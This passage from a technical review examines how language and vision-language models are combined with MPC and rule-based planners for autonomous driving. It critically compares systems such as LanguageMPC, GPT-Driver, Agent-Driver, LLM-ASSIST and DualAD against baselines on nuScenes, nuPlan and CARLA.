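$$\text{O.C.} = P_{\text{eff}} + 1.5\,t + 15\,P_{\text{acc}} + 20\,P_{\text{dist}}$$

$P_{\text{eff}}$ measures how much surrounding traffic is slowed, $t$ is the travel time in seconds, and the last two terms penalise hard braking by nearby cars and small distances to them. The formula does not include collisions, so the overall cost at roundabouts improves by only 2%, even though collisions fall from one to none and runs that fail to arrive in time from three to none.

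At junctions, the full system took 42.2 seconds, against 30.7 for plain MPC, which added about 17 points to its cost. Other parts of the cost fell by much more because the car disturbed other traffic less. Proper yielding would explain these results, but so would greater caution alone.

Plain MPC used one fixed set of weights, so part of the gain may come from letting the weights vary. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) describes controllers that vary the weights without a language model. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that adjusts the cost weights to the current state, while the vehicle model and constraints stay the same. Comparing LanguageMPC with such a policy, or with a few hand-written rules for choosing from the same pool, would show how much GPT-3.5's knowledge adds. Sha and colleagues compared LanguageMPC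 with four reinforcement-learning methods, including DQN, and LanguageMPC had the lowest overall cost, but those methods chose the controls directly instead of setting an MPC's weights.

### Instructions from passengers

Since the cost function represents driving style as weights, a passenger's instructions can change the style without retraining. In one demonstration by Sha and colleagues, the car slowed down and followed the vehicle ahead when told to drive conservatively, and overtook it when told to drive aggressively. In another, a text instruction helped the car change lanes before roadworks, so part of the knowledge came from the person who wrote the instruction.

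They also had two cars meet on a narrow road. Each car's language model reported to a central one, which instructed one car to slow down and let the other proceed. Communication removes much of the need to guess what the other driver will do, which is what makes this situation difficult. All of these are single examples, reported without success rates.

Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) tested passenger requests more systematically in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. GPT-4o-mini gives each of six cost weights a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt explains in words what each weight does, and the model must state its intention before giving the numbers. Whole numbers avoid the problems language models have with decimals and make better use of their ability to judge relative amounts. A program then divides each number by the average of the six and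 multiplies the result by a value an expert tuned by hand. This keeps the total cost in a workable range.

When a passenger said "I'm feeling dizzy", GPT-4o-mini set the weight on the acceleration penalty to 7 and the weight on speed tracking to 5. When another passenger said "I am running late", it set the reference speed to 15 m/s. After that passenger added "We are very late, please be quick", it raised the reference speed to 20 m/s and set the acceleration weight to 2 and the speed-tracking weight to 9. The passenger reads a plain description of each change and can correct it before it takes effect.

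The weights moved in sensible directions, but the driving changed little. In a merge through traffic, the car averaged 3.33 m/s for the dizzy passenger and 3.52 m/s for the late one, because the surrounding cars left little room to go faster. The dizzy passenger's ride was less smooth than the ride after the request "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally", with a higher average acceleration (0.25 m/s² against 0.22 m/s²) and a slightly higher average steering rate. A plausible explanation of the new weights therefore does not show that the passenger will feel a difference.

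In a second test, on a motorway ramp, the car had to yield to an uncooperative driver and then join the traffic. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose the controller's weights from one of two descriptions. With the description that put safety first, the car yielded but was slow to regain speed after merging. The other described the car as already in the lane and at no immediate risk of collision, and with the resulting weights the car crashed before it had merged.

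The crash happened even though the cost function contained a very large penalty, which GPT-4o-mini could not change, for trajectories with a collision probability above 5%. Switching from the cautious description to the assertive one after the merge solved the problem, but a person or a perception system then has to detect when the merge is over.

In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the language model change the MPC's limits as well as its weights on a one-tenth-scale racing car. One language-model module checks a couple of seconds of driving data against the passenger's instruction. If they don't match, another module rewrites the MPC's parameters. When told to reverse, the system set both the minimum and maximum speed to −1 m/s. Such a limit is much stronger than a soft constraint, but setting it this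 way also removes some protection, because the MPC can only enforce the limits it receives.

The simulation tests used four instructions: stay away from the walls, hold a given speed, reverse, and drive less jerkily. Without hints about what the controller's parameters do, Qwen2.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model, reduced the average error by only 0.5% compared with the default settings. The smaller Phi-3-mini made the average error far worse, and when told to reduce jerkiness, it raised the acceleration error from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s². With hints, both models reduced the average error by about 40% compared with the default, and Qwen2.5 reached 52% after fine-tuning on examples from GPT-4o.

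These percentages measure how well the car follows instructions more than how well it drives, because the default controller never received the instructions and so does badly when the test is to drive backwards. The results do show that small models needed specific knowledge about the controller, which general knowledge of driving did not replace. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026) continues this line of work by training the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it partly for how well the car drives with the new parameters.

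### Adding a camera

LanguageMPC relies on a program to describe the scene. Later systems use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. In *VLM-MPC* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the open model LLaVA receives the front-camera image, a short description of the weather and road, and the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead. LLaVA then sets the MPC's planning horizon, cost weights, desired speed and desired time gap. The MPC controls speed but not steering.

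Unlike LanguageMPC, VLM-MPC lets the model write the numbers directly. The first prompt for each scene includes typical values to keep these numbers reasonable. Long and colleagues obtained the typical values by fitting the MPC to recorded driving in nuScenes. At a rainy junction in Boston, LLaVA began with a desired speed of 6.5 m/s, almost exactly one of the typical values, and lowered it to 2 m/s as the car came closer. However, the typical values are a limited guide to good driving, because they include the same desired speed for a rainy night away from junctions as for a clear day.

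Removing the typical values made the ride much less smooth on rainy nights. Without the description of the surroundings, LLaVA produced usable parameters in only 87.5% of scenes, down from 99.7%, even though it still had the image.

The main comparison was with a language model that planned the car's motion itself. Its most extreme plan required braking at 23.2 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity, while every version with an MPC stayed within 3.5 m/s². Long and colleagues also measured the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, and treated one second as the safety threshold. This time never fell below 1.10 seconds for an MPC with fixed typical values and no language model, or below 1.03 seconds for VLM-MPC, so both were safe by this test. VLM-MPC had the longer minimum time in six of eight combinations of weather, light and road type, and was slightly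 smoother in all eight. The experiment gives strong evidence that adding an MPC to a language model helps, but weaker evidence that the language model improves on an MPC with fixed values.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, use the camera to set physical limits instead of preferences. Every two seconds, a VLM labels the road surface as dry, wet or snowy, and also labels the weather, the time of day and the street lighting. It reports labels because, as Yang and colleagues argue, such models judge categories more reliably than precise values. A table converts the surface into a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, which limits braking and cornering together:

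$$\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2}\le \mu g$$

Here $a_x$ is the acceleration along the road, $a_y$ is the sideways acceleration in a bend, and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. At 50 km/h in a bend with a radius of 100 metres, cornering requires 1.93 m/s². On a dry road, about 7.6 m/s² remains for braking. On snow, the tyres can provide only 1.96 m/s² in total, which leaves less than 0.4 m/s² for braking, so the car has to slow down before the bend. Poor visibility also increases the required distance to the car ahead.

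In CARLA, with a car ahead that brakes hard to a stop, the full system succeeded in all 54 runs. A version that always assumed a dry road and good visibility succeeded in 82%, a reproduction of VLM-MPC in 76%, and plain MPC in 52%. On snow, VLM-MPC succeeded in half its runs. It kept a safe distance but took bends too fast, which a lower desired speed could have prevented. (The original does not steer, so Yang and colleagues had to add a simple steering controller, which may have contributed to its failures.)

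This is the clearest benefit of any system in this group, but commonsense reasoning plays a small part in it. The table encodes the knowledge that snow is slippery, so the VLM only has to recognize the snow. It got all four labels right in 42.5% of test images without extra training, and in 98.3% after training on 8,448 labelled images from the same simulator. An ordinary image classifier might do as well, but the experiments did not include one.

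### Changing the control problem

The language model can also choose which control problem the MPC solves. In *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o uses an overhead image of the traffic to choose whether to move left, move right or stay in lane. A program called MPC Builder then assembles a suitable control problem from reusable parts, such as lane keeping, following a car and keeping clear of a neighbouring car.

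If the requested lane change would break a constraint, MPC Builder first sets an intermediate problem. The car still follows the constraints of its current task, while an added cost term steers it towards a state where the lane change is possible. If this takes too long, MPC Builder rejects the request and notifies GPT-4o.

Atsuta and colleagues ran 30 simulations in dense motorway traffic, with a prompt that described the passengers as in a hurry, and none ended in a collision. When a simpler controller that did not plan around other cars carried out GPT-4o's choices, only four runs succeeded. Of the 133 lane changes that GPT-4o requested in the full system, MPC Builder assisted seven and rejected two. When they removed the instruction about safe distances from the prompt, MPC Builder had to assist 52 of 158 lane changes, but there were still no collisions.

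Even these constraints are not strictly hard, because the solver cannot enforce limits exactly. Instead, it adds a penalty of 100 to the cost of any step that breaks one. The constraints differ from LanguageMPC's guidance in that GPT-4o does not control the size of the penalty.

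## Writing the trajectory itself as text

In the systems described so far, a conventional program works out exactly where the car will go. GPT-Driver replaces that program with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which writes the car's next six planned positions as a line of text. Sha and colleagues had deliberately avoided asking GPT-3.5 for such exact numbers in LanguageMPC.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023) also hoped that a language model would bring commonsense to planning. In *GPT-Driver*, they turned planning itself into a language task.

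### From the scene to six waypoints

UniAD, an end-to-end driving network that works from camera images, supplies the perception and prediction. A program turns its output into one line per object, with the object's type, current position and expected position in three seconds. The prompt also gives the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and turning rate, its positions over the past two seconds, and a goal (left, right or forward), but no map. GPT-3.5 answers with the notable objects, when each comes too close, a meta-action and six waypoints half a second apart.

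Positions are in metres from the ego vehicle, with the sideways distance first and the distance ahead second. In the paper's example, the car is moving at about 2.9 m/s and has to turn right. An adult at (−1.21, 6.78), slightly to the left and nearly seven metres ahead, is walking in the same direction with an animal alongside. The expected answer lists both as inside the car's safety zone after one second. It then gives the meta-action, a right turn at constant speed, followed by the waypoints, from (0.11, 1.14) to (5.49, 5.58).

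The published code for *GPT-Driver* keeps the prompt short by leaving out every object that is more than 20 metres ahead or to the side, or that will move beyond that range within three seconds. A car ten metres ahead travelling at 30 km/h will be 35 metres from the ego vehicle's present position after three seconds, so the prompt omits it, although a human driver would probably watch that car most closely.

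### Coordinates as tokens

Learned planners usually train by regression. The network outputs numbers, and training reduces their total distance from the human driver's waypoints $(\hat x_i,\hat y_i)$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\big(|x_i-\hat x_i|+|y_i-\hat y_i|\big)$$

GPT-Driver uses the ordinary training loss of a language model instead. The human driver's trajectory, written out as text, becomes a series of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$, and training raises the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it:

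$$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P(w_n\mid \text{prompt},w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

GPT-3.5's tokenizer splits 23.17 into the tokens "23", "." and "17". The model therefore chooses the metres first and then the centimetres, each time from the tokens in its vocabulary. Mao and colleagues expected this to help with distant waypoints, because they thought a regression network was imprecise at larger values when the same output had to cover everything from 0 to over 50.

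Suppose the correct coordinate is 23.17, and the model gives "23" a probability of 0.6, the decimal point a probability of almost 1, and "17" a probability of 0.5. The loss is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.5, or about 1.2. It would be the same whether the remaining 40% for the first token went to "22" or to "57", although "22" is off by one metre and "57" by 34 metres. The coordinates 22.99 and 23.01 are only two centimetres apart, but the decimal point is the only token they share. Because the loss doesn't measure distance, the model must learn which numbers are close together from its earlier training and from the driving examples.

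### Where the written reasoning comes from

For every training scene, a program rather than a person generated the reasoning that GPT-3.5 learned to imitate. The program projects the car's path from its current velocity and acceleration, as if nothing were in the way, then looks for objects whose predicted positions come too close to that path. In the published code, "too close" means less than three metres ahead and less than one metre to the side, after allowing for the size of the car and the object.

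This rule reproduces the example above. After one second, the imaginary car has moved 2.8 metres, and the adult, walking steadily, is about 8.0 metres from the starting point. The distance between their centres has fallen from 5.9 metres half a second earlier to 5.2 metres, just inside the limit of roughly 5.4 metres for a pedestrian, so the program writes that the adult is in the safety zone at 1.0 seconds.

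A program derives the meta-action from the recording of what the human driver did next. It labels the manoeuvre a turn if the car ends up more than four metres to one side, and a lane change if the car ends up between two and four metres to one side, so a gentle bend can count as a lane change. It labels the speed "constant" if the distance covered per half second changes by less than half a metre, so the car in the example gets that label even though it speeds up from 2.9 to 3.7 m/s.

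It is hard to call this commonsense, because the training teaches GPT-3.5 to report the result of an overlap check, phrased as reasoning. The examples never explain that a child may follow a ball, or that a stopped truck may be unloading. They can also miss things that matter, such as a person standing in the side street the car is about to turn into, because the imaginary path runs almost straight ahead even before a turn.

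Some of GPT-3.5's general knowledge may still influence the coordinates, but the written reasoning is not evidence of that, because a short program can produce the same sentences. Comparing the model with a version trained to write only the waypoints would show whether the reasoning improves the plan. The code has a setting for this, but Mao and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

### Results on nuScenes

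Researchers average the distance error on nuScenes in two ways. UniAD's method takes the errors at exactly one, two and three seconds and averages them. ST-P3, an earlier camera-based planner, averages the errors at all the waypoints up to each of those times, then averages the three results. If the errors at the six waypoints are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 metres, UniAD's method gives 0.67 metres and ST-P3's gives 0.35. The collision rates also differ, partly because ST-P3's method includes pedestrians and UniAD's counts only vehicles.

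By UniAD's method, Mao and colleagues obtained these results:

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, distance error | 0.48 m | 0.96 m | 1.65 m | 1.03 m |
| GPT-Driver, distance error | 0.27 m | 0.74 m | 1.52 m | 0.84 m |
| UniAD, collisions | 0.05% | 0.17% | 0.71% | 0.31% |
| GPT-Driver, collisions | 0.07% | 0.15% | 1.10% | 0.44% |

GPT-Driver stayed closer than UniAD to the human driver's path but collided more often. Its error was 44% lower at one second but only 8% lower at three. This fits the simpler explanation that the model reads the car's current speed and carries it forward, which works very well for one second and less well for three. If splitting numbers into metres and centimetres mainly helped with distant waypoints, the advantage should have grown with time.

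The collision comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-Driver because UniAD runs an optimiser on its finished trajectory to move it away from obstacles. The numbers of collisions are also small, and the gap at three seconds is about 20 scenes in 5,000.

GPT-Driver did best relative to UniAD when both had little training data:

| Share of training data | GPT-Driver | UniAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.89 m, 1.24% collisions | 5.37 m, 6.86% collisions |
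| 10% | 1.20 m, 0.95% | 1.80 m, 1.31% |
| 50% | 1.01 m, 0.75% | 1.42 m, 0.49% |
| 100% | 0.84 m, 0.44% | 1.03 m, 0.31% |

Mao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that GPT-3.5 generalises well. It evidently needs fewer examples to produce a plausible trajectory, but that could come from its ability to continue a series of numbers, since the prompt contains the car's last four positions and the answer is the next six.

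Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 did badly. With up to five worked examples in the prompt, its average error was 3.17 metres and its collision rate was 5.30%. The prompting was weak, because the code takes examples from the training set in order instead of looking for similar scenes the way DiLu does. Still, these results don't suggest that general knowledge of driving is enough to write a usable trajectory.

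### How far the car's own motion goes

Several months before GPT-Driver appeared, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small three-layer network to plan on nuScenes without any perception. Given only the car's past path, it had an average error of 0.97 metres by ST-P3's method. Adding acceleration and speed reduced the error to 0.35 metres, and also adding a command to turn left, turn right or go straight reduced it to 0.29. GPT-Driver, whose prompt contains all of this information and the surrounding objects, had an average error of 0.44 metres.

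The command reveals part of the trajectory that the planner is supposed to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "right" if the human driver moved more than two metres to the right within the next three seconds. A navigation system can provide the next turn, but not whether the driver will begin it within three seconds. The goal in GPT-Driver's prompt also comes from the recorded drive.

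The small network had a slightly higher collision rate than GPT-Driver, at 0.19% against 0.17%. This is a difference of about one scene, and the measurement is too coarse for such a small gap to mean much. It divides the road into squares half a metre wide and treats a square as occupied if an object touches it. As a result, about 2% of the human drivers' trajectories count as collisions, although none of the drivers hit anything.

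Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected to giving the network the past path, because a human driver, not the planner, had produced it. They removed it, kept the speed, acceleration, heading information and command, and still got an error of 0.35 metres. Driving straight on at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres, or roughly 1.5 metres by UniAD's method. By that estimate, GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt and GPT-Driver with 1% of the training data both did worse than this rule, which ignores the road.

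These scores arise because most of nuScenes is straight driving and because planners with cameras also rely heavily on the speed reading. When Li and colleagues fed blank images to VAD, another end-to-end network, it could no longer detect anything, yet its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images but set the speed reading to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres.

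They also found that perception does help on one measure, how often trajectories cross the edge of the road. The trajectories from their network without perception did so in 2.93% of scenes, compared with 1.72% for UniAD without its optimiser and 8.62% for driving straight on. GPT-Driver has no map, so road-edge crossings would have been an informative test of it, but Mao and colleagues did not measure them.

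GPT-Driver may still take other road users into account, but a low distance error on nuScenes can't show that it does, let alone that it understands what they are doing. Zhai and colleagues called their own network an impractical toy. A survey of later methods, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), likewise treats open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators.

### Agent-Driver and its reply

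Some of the same researchers soon built a larger system around the same idea. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving*, present Agent-Driver, which splits GPT-Driver's single answer into several steps. GPT-3.5 first decides what it needs to know about the scene and requests it through more than 20 functions, such as one that returns the objects in front of the car and another that gives the distance to the road's edge. It then retrieves a similar past drive, lists the notable objects and chooses one of 31 combinations of manoeuvre and speed. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 writes the six waypoints. If the trajectory $\hat\tau$ leads to a collision, an optimiser replaces it with

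$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\ \lambda_1\lVert\tau-\hat\tau\rVert^2+\lambda_2F_{\text{col}}(\tau)$$

where $F_{\text{col}}$ grows as the trajectory gets closer to obstacles, and the first term keeps the new trajectory near the original.

Agent-Driver also has a "commonsense memory". The published example contains five written rules, including to avoid collisions, stay on drivable ground and keep a safe distance from objects in front. Another rule is to pay attention to the car's own state and past path, which helps a planner score well on nuScenes.

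The search for a similar past drive begins from the same information. It compares the car's motion, past path and goal, but not the other traffic. GPT-3.5 then picks one of the best matches based on their full descriptions. In the published example, the car is travelling at 1.8 m/s, and GPT-3.5 picks a scene where the car was travelling at 1.9 m/s. The prompt then includes the trajectory the human driver followed in that scene.

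By UniAD's method, Agent-Driver reduced the average error to 0.74 metres and the collision rate to 0.21%. To find out where the improvement came from, Mao and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, using 10% of the training data:

| Version | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Everything except the optimiser | 0.35% |
| Also without the commonsense memory | 0.37% |
| Also without the list of notable objects | 0.38% |
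| Also without the choice of manoeuvre | 0.40% |
| Also without the function calls | 0.40% |
| Also without past drives | 0.42% |
| Everything, including the optimiser | 0.23% |

Each "also without" row removes the optimiser and the one part named. The distance error stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 metres. Removing the commonsense memory worsened the result in about one scene in 5,000. The optimiser, which calculates with measured positions and contains no knowledge of traffic, made by far the largest difference.

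Even that gain may come with more road-edge crossings. Li and colleagues found that UniAD's optimiser reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but increased road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it moves the trajectory away from cars without checking where the road ends. Agent-Driver's optimiser follows UniAD's and has no term for the road edge either.

Mao and colleagues responded to the criticism about the car's own motion by testing Agent-Driver with different inputs, again using 10% of the data. The full system had an error of 0.80 metres and a collision rate of 0.23%. With only the car's motion as input, the figures were 0.93 metres and 0.32%. Removing the car's motion from the full system gave 1.00 metres and 0.32%, about the same as UniAD. The researchers concluded that Agent-Driver does not rely on the car's motion alone, and added that UniAD and VAD also use it.

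This reply is partly convincing, because the version without the car's motion must be getting useful information from the scene. However, their motion-only baseline is a language model trained on a tenth of the data, and the small networks are a harder test. Trained on all the data, Agent-Driver has an error of 0.37 metres by ST-P3's method, compared with 0.35 for Li and colleagues' network and 0.29 for Zhai and colleagues'. Its collision rate of 0.09% is lower than the 0.19% of Zhai and colleagues' network, but the optimiser could explain the difference.

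Mao and colleagues also tested Agent-Driver in closed loop, on ten routes in CARLA. It completed 91.4% of the route on average, more than any of the five planners they compared it with, including VAD at 87.3%. But it scored lower than VAD, 57.3 to 64.3, on the driving score, which also penalises collisions, red-light violations and other infractions, even though it had a lower collision rate than VAD on nuScenes.

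Later work has kept the function calls more than the written coordinates. Many camera-based models now use a separate decoder to produce the trajectory. *AgentThink* (2025) based its tools on Agent-Driver's. The library in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) has 27 functions and adds a sensible precaution. If the detector finds no object of the requested kind, the model must treat the result as inconclusive, because the detector may have missed one.

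### The same task with Qwen3

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026) applied newer, downloadable models to GPT-Driver's original task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the GPT-Driver data, including the automatically generated reasoning, then used it as a teacher for Qwen3-1.7B, a student model about a fifth of the size that might fit on a car's computer.

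An ordinary student is prone to covariate shift, because it learns from correct text but has to continue from its own when it drives. If it writes "12" instead of "1" in the first waypoint, the remaining waypoints start from a false speed. On-policy distillation trains the student on answers it has written itself. For a prompt $x$, the student writes an answer $y$, and training reduces the difference between the two models' predictions at every token:

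$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}D\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n}),\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. Because the comparison covers all possible tokens, a student that writes "3" can also learn that "4" would have been nearly as good and "9" would not. In practice, half the training examples were the student's own answers and half were recorded ones.

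A second student learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on the probabilities that the teacher and the student assigned to each token the student wrote. Its average error was 0.579 metres by ST-P3's method, compared with 0.373 for the distilled student and 0.355 for the teacher. By UniAD's method, the errors were 1.092, 0.772 and 0.730 metres, in the same order. A program could not read four of the teacher's 5,119 answers as trajectories, but it could read all of the students' answers.

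The distilled student lost only about 5% in accuracy. But Afsharrad and colleagues did not train a small model on the recorded trajectories alone, so it is unclear how much of the student's success came from the teacher. They also chose the best version of each model on the same scenes they used to report results, which probably makes all the scores slightly too high.

Both Qwen3 models improved on GPT-Driver. Next to the networks without perception, the progress looks smaller:

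| Planner | Information about other road users | Distance error (ST-P3's method) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues' network | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| Li and colleagues' network | No | 0.35 m | counted differently |
| GPT-Driver | Yes | 0.44 m | 0.17% |
| Agent-Driver | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.09% |
| Qwen3-8B teacher | Yes | 0.355 m | 0.101% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | Yes | 0.373 m | 0.138% |

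The teacher's lower collision rate is slight evidence that it uses the prompt's information about other road users, though the difference from Zhai and colleagues' network is only four or five scenes. Its distance error is no lower than that of a network given little more than the car's speed.

Averages like these can also hide serious mistakes. In the one turn that Afsharrad and colleagues illustrate, the teacher followed the bend with an average error of 1.51 metres. Both students drove almost straight on, with errors of 3.09 metres for the distilled one and 6.29 metres for the other. In a closed-loop test, they would have had to continue planning from the wrong place. Afsharrad and colleagues left such a test to future work, as Mao and colleagues had done with GPT-Driver in 2023.

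## Advising a rule-based planner

GPT-Driver had the language model generate the exact path. Other researchers kept a planner that already drives well and used the language model to correct it. Most built on PDM-Closed, the core of the system that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, or compared their results with it. PDM-Closed makes so few mistakes in ordinary traffic that advice can improve it only slightly, so the reported gains depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose.

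### How PDM-Closed chooses a trajectory

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that no single target speed suits IDM everywhere. Some made the car aggressive, and others made it too slow. PDM-Closed therefore runs IDM with several settings and compares the results.

PDM-Closed first searches the map for the lanes along the route and takes their centre line. It then predicts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction, and builds 15 candidate trajectories from five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) and three positions (on the centre line, or one metre to either side). The planner simulates four seconds of each candidate with a steering controller and a simple vehicle model, and scores the resulting movement. It follows the candidate with the highest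 score, but brakes hard if that candidate would collide within two seconds.

The score closely resembles nuPlan's own. Researchers also use it as the test score on NAVSIM, and *Driving with Advice* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives that version as

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The three safety factors in front of the fraction measure whether the car avoids causing a collision (NC), stays on the drivable area (DAC) and drives in the right direction (DDC). The fraction is a weighted average of time to collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C), each scored from 0 to 1.

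A safe, comfortable candidate that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 4 + 2) / 12, or 0.92. One that makes full progress but follows the car ahead too closely scores (0 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.58. One that hits a parked car scores zero, regardless of its progress or comfort.

On Val14, a set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 93 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths and 92 when they reacted to the ego vehicle. Plain IDM scored 76 and 77, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed's score fell to 89 without the sideways positions, 88 without the range of speeds and 86 without the predictions.

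The main limit is that all 15 candidates stay in the same lane. Moving a metre to the side is enough to pass a cyclist near the kerb, but not to go round a van that blocks the lane. Dauner and colleagues left out lane changes because attempts often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes. PDM-Closed also needs a detailed map and the exact positions of everything around the car, which nuPlan supplies without errors.

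PDM-Closed's predictions do not account for intentions. It predicts that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will stay there and that a parked car with its indicator on will stay parked, and it changes these predictions only once the pedestrian or car moves. Driving commonsense could plausibly improve both predictions.

### New settings for PDM-Closed

In *LLM-ASSIST* (Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024), a program queries GPT-3 when PDM-Closed scores its best candidate trajectory below a threshold. The program sends a text description of the scene, with the recent positions and speeds of nearby road users and the candidates' scores.

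In one variant, GPT-3 writes a new trajectory. In the other, it changes PDM-Closed's settings: the sideways position, the target speed, the gaps to keep, the limits on acceleration and braking, and whether to allow the emergency brake. PDM-Closed then builds and scores new candidates. If none is good enough, the program queries GPT-3 again, up to four times. It then uses the trajectory with the highest predicted score.

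| On Val14 | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed alone | 92.51 | 91.79 |
| GPT-3 writes the trajectory | 90.11 | 90.32 |
| GPT-3 changes the settings | 93.05 | 92.20 |

Only the settings variant helped. When GPT-3 wrote the trajectory at every step without PDM-Closed, it scored just 18 and 22 on a sample of 140 scenarios.

A gain of about half a point is small, even for a planner with little room to improve. It includes collisions in roughly three fewer of the 1,114 scenarios. Sharan and colleagues also report 11% fewer dangerous events, but that category includes near collisions and harsh acceleration. The reactive score varied from 91.91 to 92.24 when they changed GPT-3's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers. That range is almost as large as the gain. Replacing GPT-3 with GPT-4 lowered the score to 91.11, below that of PDM-Closed alone.

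Much of the benefit may come from letting GPT-3 control the emergency brake. When the program could ask GPT-3 only once per step, the reactive score was 91.85 without that control and 92.16 with it, so most of that version's gain over PDM-Closed came with this one setting.

Sharan and colleagues also tested whether PDM-Closed could find better settings without a language model by giving it 8,505 candidates at every step. Its score in recorded traffic fell to 77.78. It made more progress, but the share of scenarios in which it kept a safe time to collision dropped from 93% to 63%.

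They suspect the constant-speed predictions are the cause. With thousands of candidates, some will score well only because they fit through a gap that exists if everyone drives exactly as predicted, and the planner will tend to pick one of those. So GPT-3 did more than add options, but it tried only a few settings, and only when the score was low. A short list of alternatives chosen by an engineer for the same moments would have been a fairer comparison.

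*LiloDriver* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose settings for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. A neural network converts each scene into a vector, and a program groups scenes with similar vectors. For each group, the program tries a grid of settings in simulation and stores the set that performs best. During driving, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters reads a description of the scene and a few stored cases, then picks one of the stored sets.

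LiloDriver's language model chooses a driving style every 15 seconds, not in response to danger. A nuPlan scenario also lasts 15 seconds, so in effect the model picks one style for the whole scene. It cannot change that style when a pedestrian appears halfway through, although PDM-Closed still simulates and scores candidate trajectories at every step.

In recorded traffic, LiloDriver raised PDM-Closed's score from 92.81 to 93.33 on Val14 and from 65.07 to 72.10 on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios. A version without the language model scored 69.19 on Test14-hard, so about four of the seven points gained there came from the rest of the system. Yao and colleagues do not explain how that version chose its settings, so it is hard to attribute the remaining three points to commonsense.

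The stored settings seem useful outside the scenes they came from. When Yao and colleagues added examples of driving near many vehicles to the memory, the score for lane-change scenes rose from 57.1 to 62.3, even though they had not yet added any of the new lane-change examples.

### Advice that can only slow the car

*DualAD* (Wang, Kaufeld and Betz, 2024) gives the language model control over a speed limit and leaves the planner's settings unchanged. It tests this with three rule-based planners: plain IDM; Lattice-IDM, which searches a grid of possible paths and uses IDM for the speed; and Frenetix, which samples many smooth trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost.

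A program first describes each road user relative to the ego vehicle's planned path. A car might be "29.8 meters ahead and directly in line with the ego", and the text also gives its direction of movement. In particular, it notes whether the car is moving towards the planned path or away from it. The language model then suggests a speed between 0 and 15 m/s, and the system uses the lower of the two speeds:

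$$v=\min(v_{\text{planner}},\,v_{\text{LLM}})$$

If the planner's target speed is 10 m/s and the model suggests 4 m/s, the car aims for 4 m/s. If the model suggests 13 m/s, the target stays at 10 m/s. The suggestion therefore takes effect whenever it is lower than the planner's target, whether or not the planner has detected a danger.

The main test used 55 difficult nuPlan scenarios. Most results come from GLM-4-Flash, a fairly weak model, but the Frenetix result in reactive traffic comes from GPT-4o.

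| Base planner | Recorded traffic, alone | With advice | Reactive traffic, alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 50.1 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 40.3 |
| Lattice-IDM | 52.4 | 60.3 | 39.8 | 57.3 |
| Frenetix | 78.8 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

The 17-point gain for Lattice-IDM is the largest of any system in this group, but the choice of scenarios may have inflated it. Wang and colleagues picked the 55 scenarios where IDM had its worst reactive scores, so almost any change to a planner that uses IDM's speed control is likely to look like an improvement. Comparing the system with a version that simply drove 20% slower would have shown how much the language model's judgement mattered. That comparison would have been especially useful because general caution explained many of the successes in Jia and Li's tests of remembered cases. Frenetix, the strongest of the three planners, gained almost nothing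 in reactive traffic and lost three points in recorded traffic.

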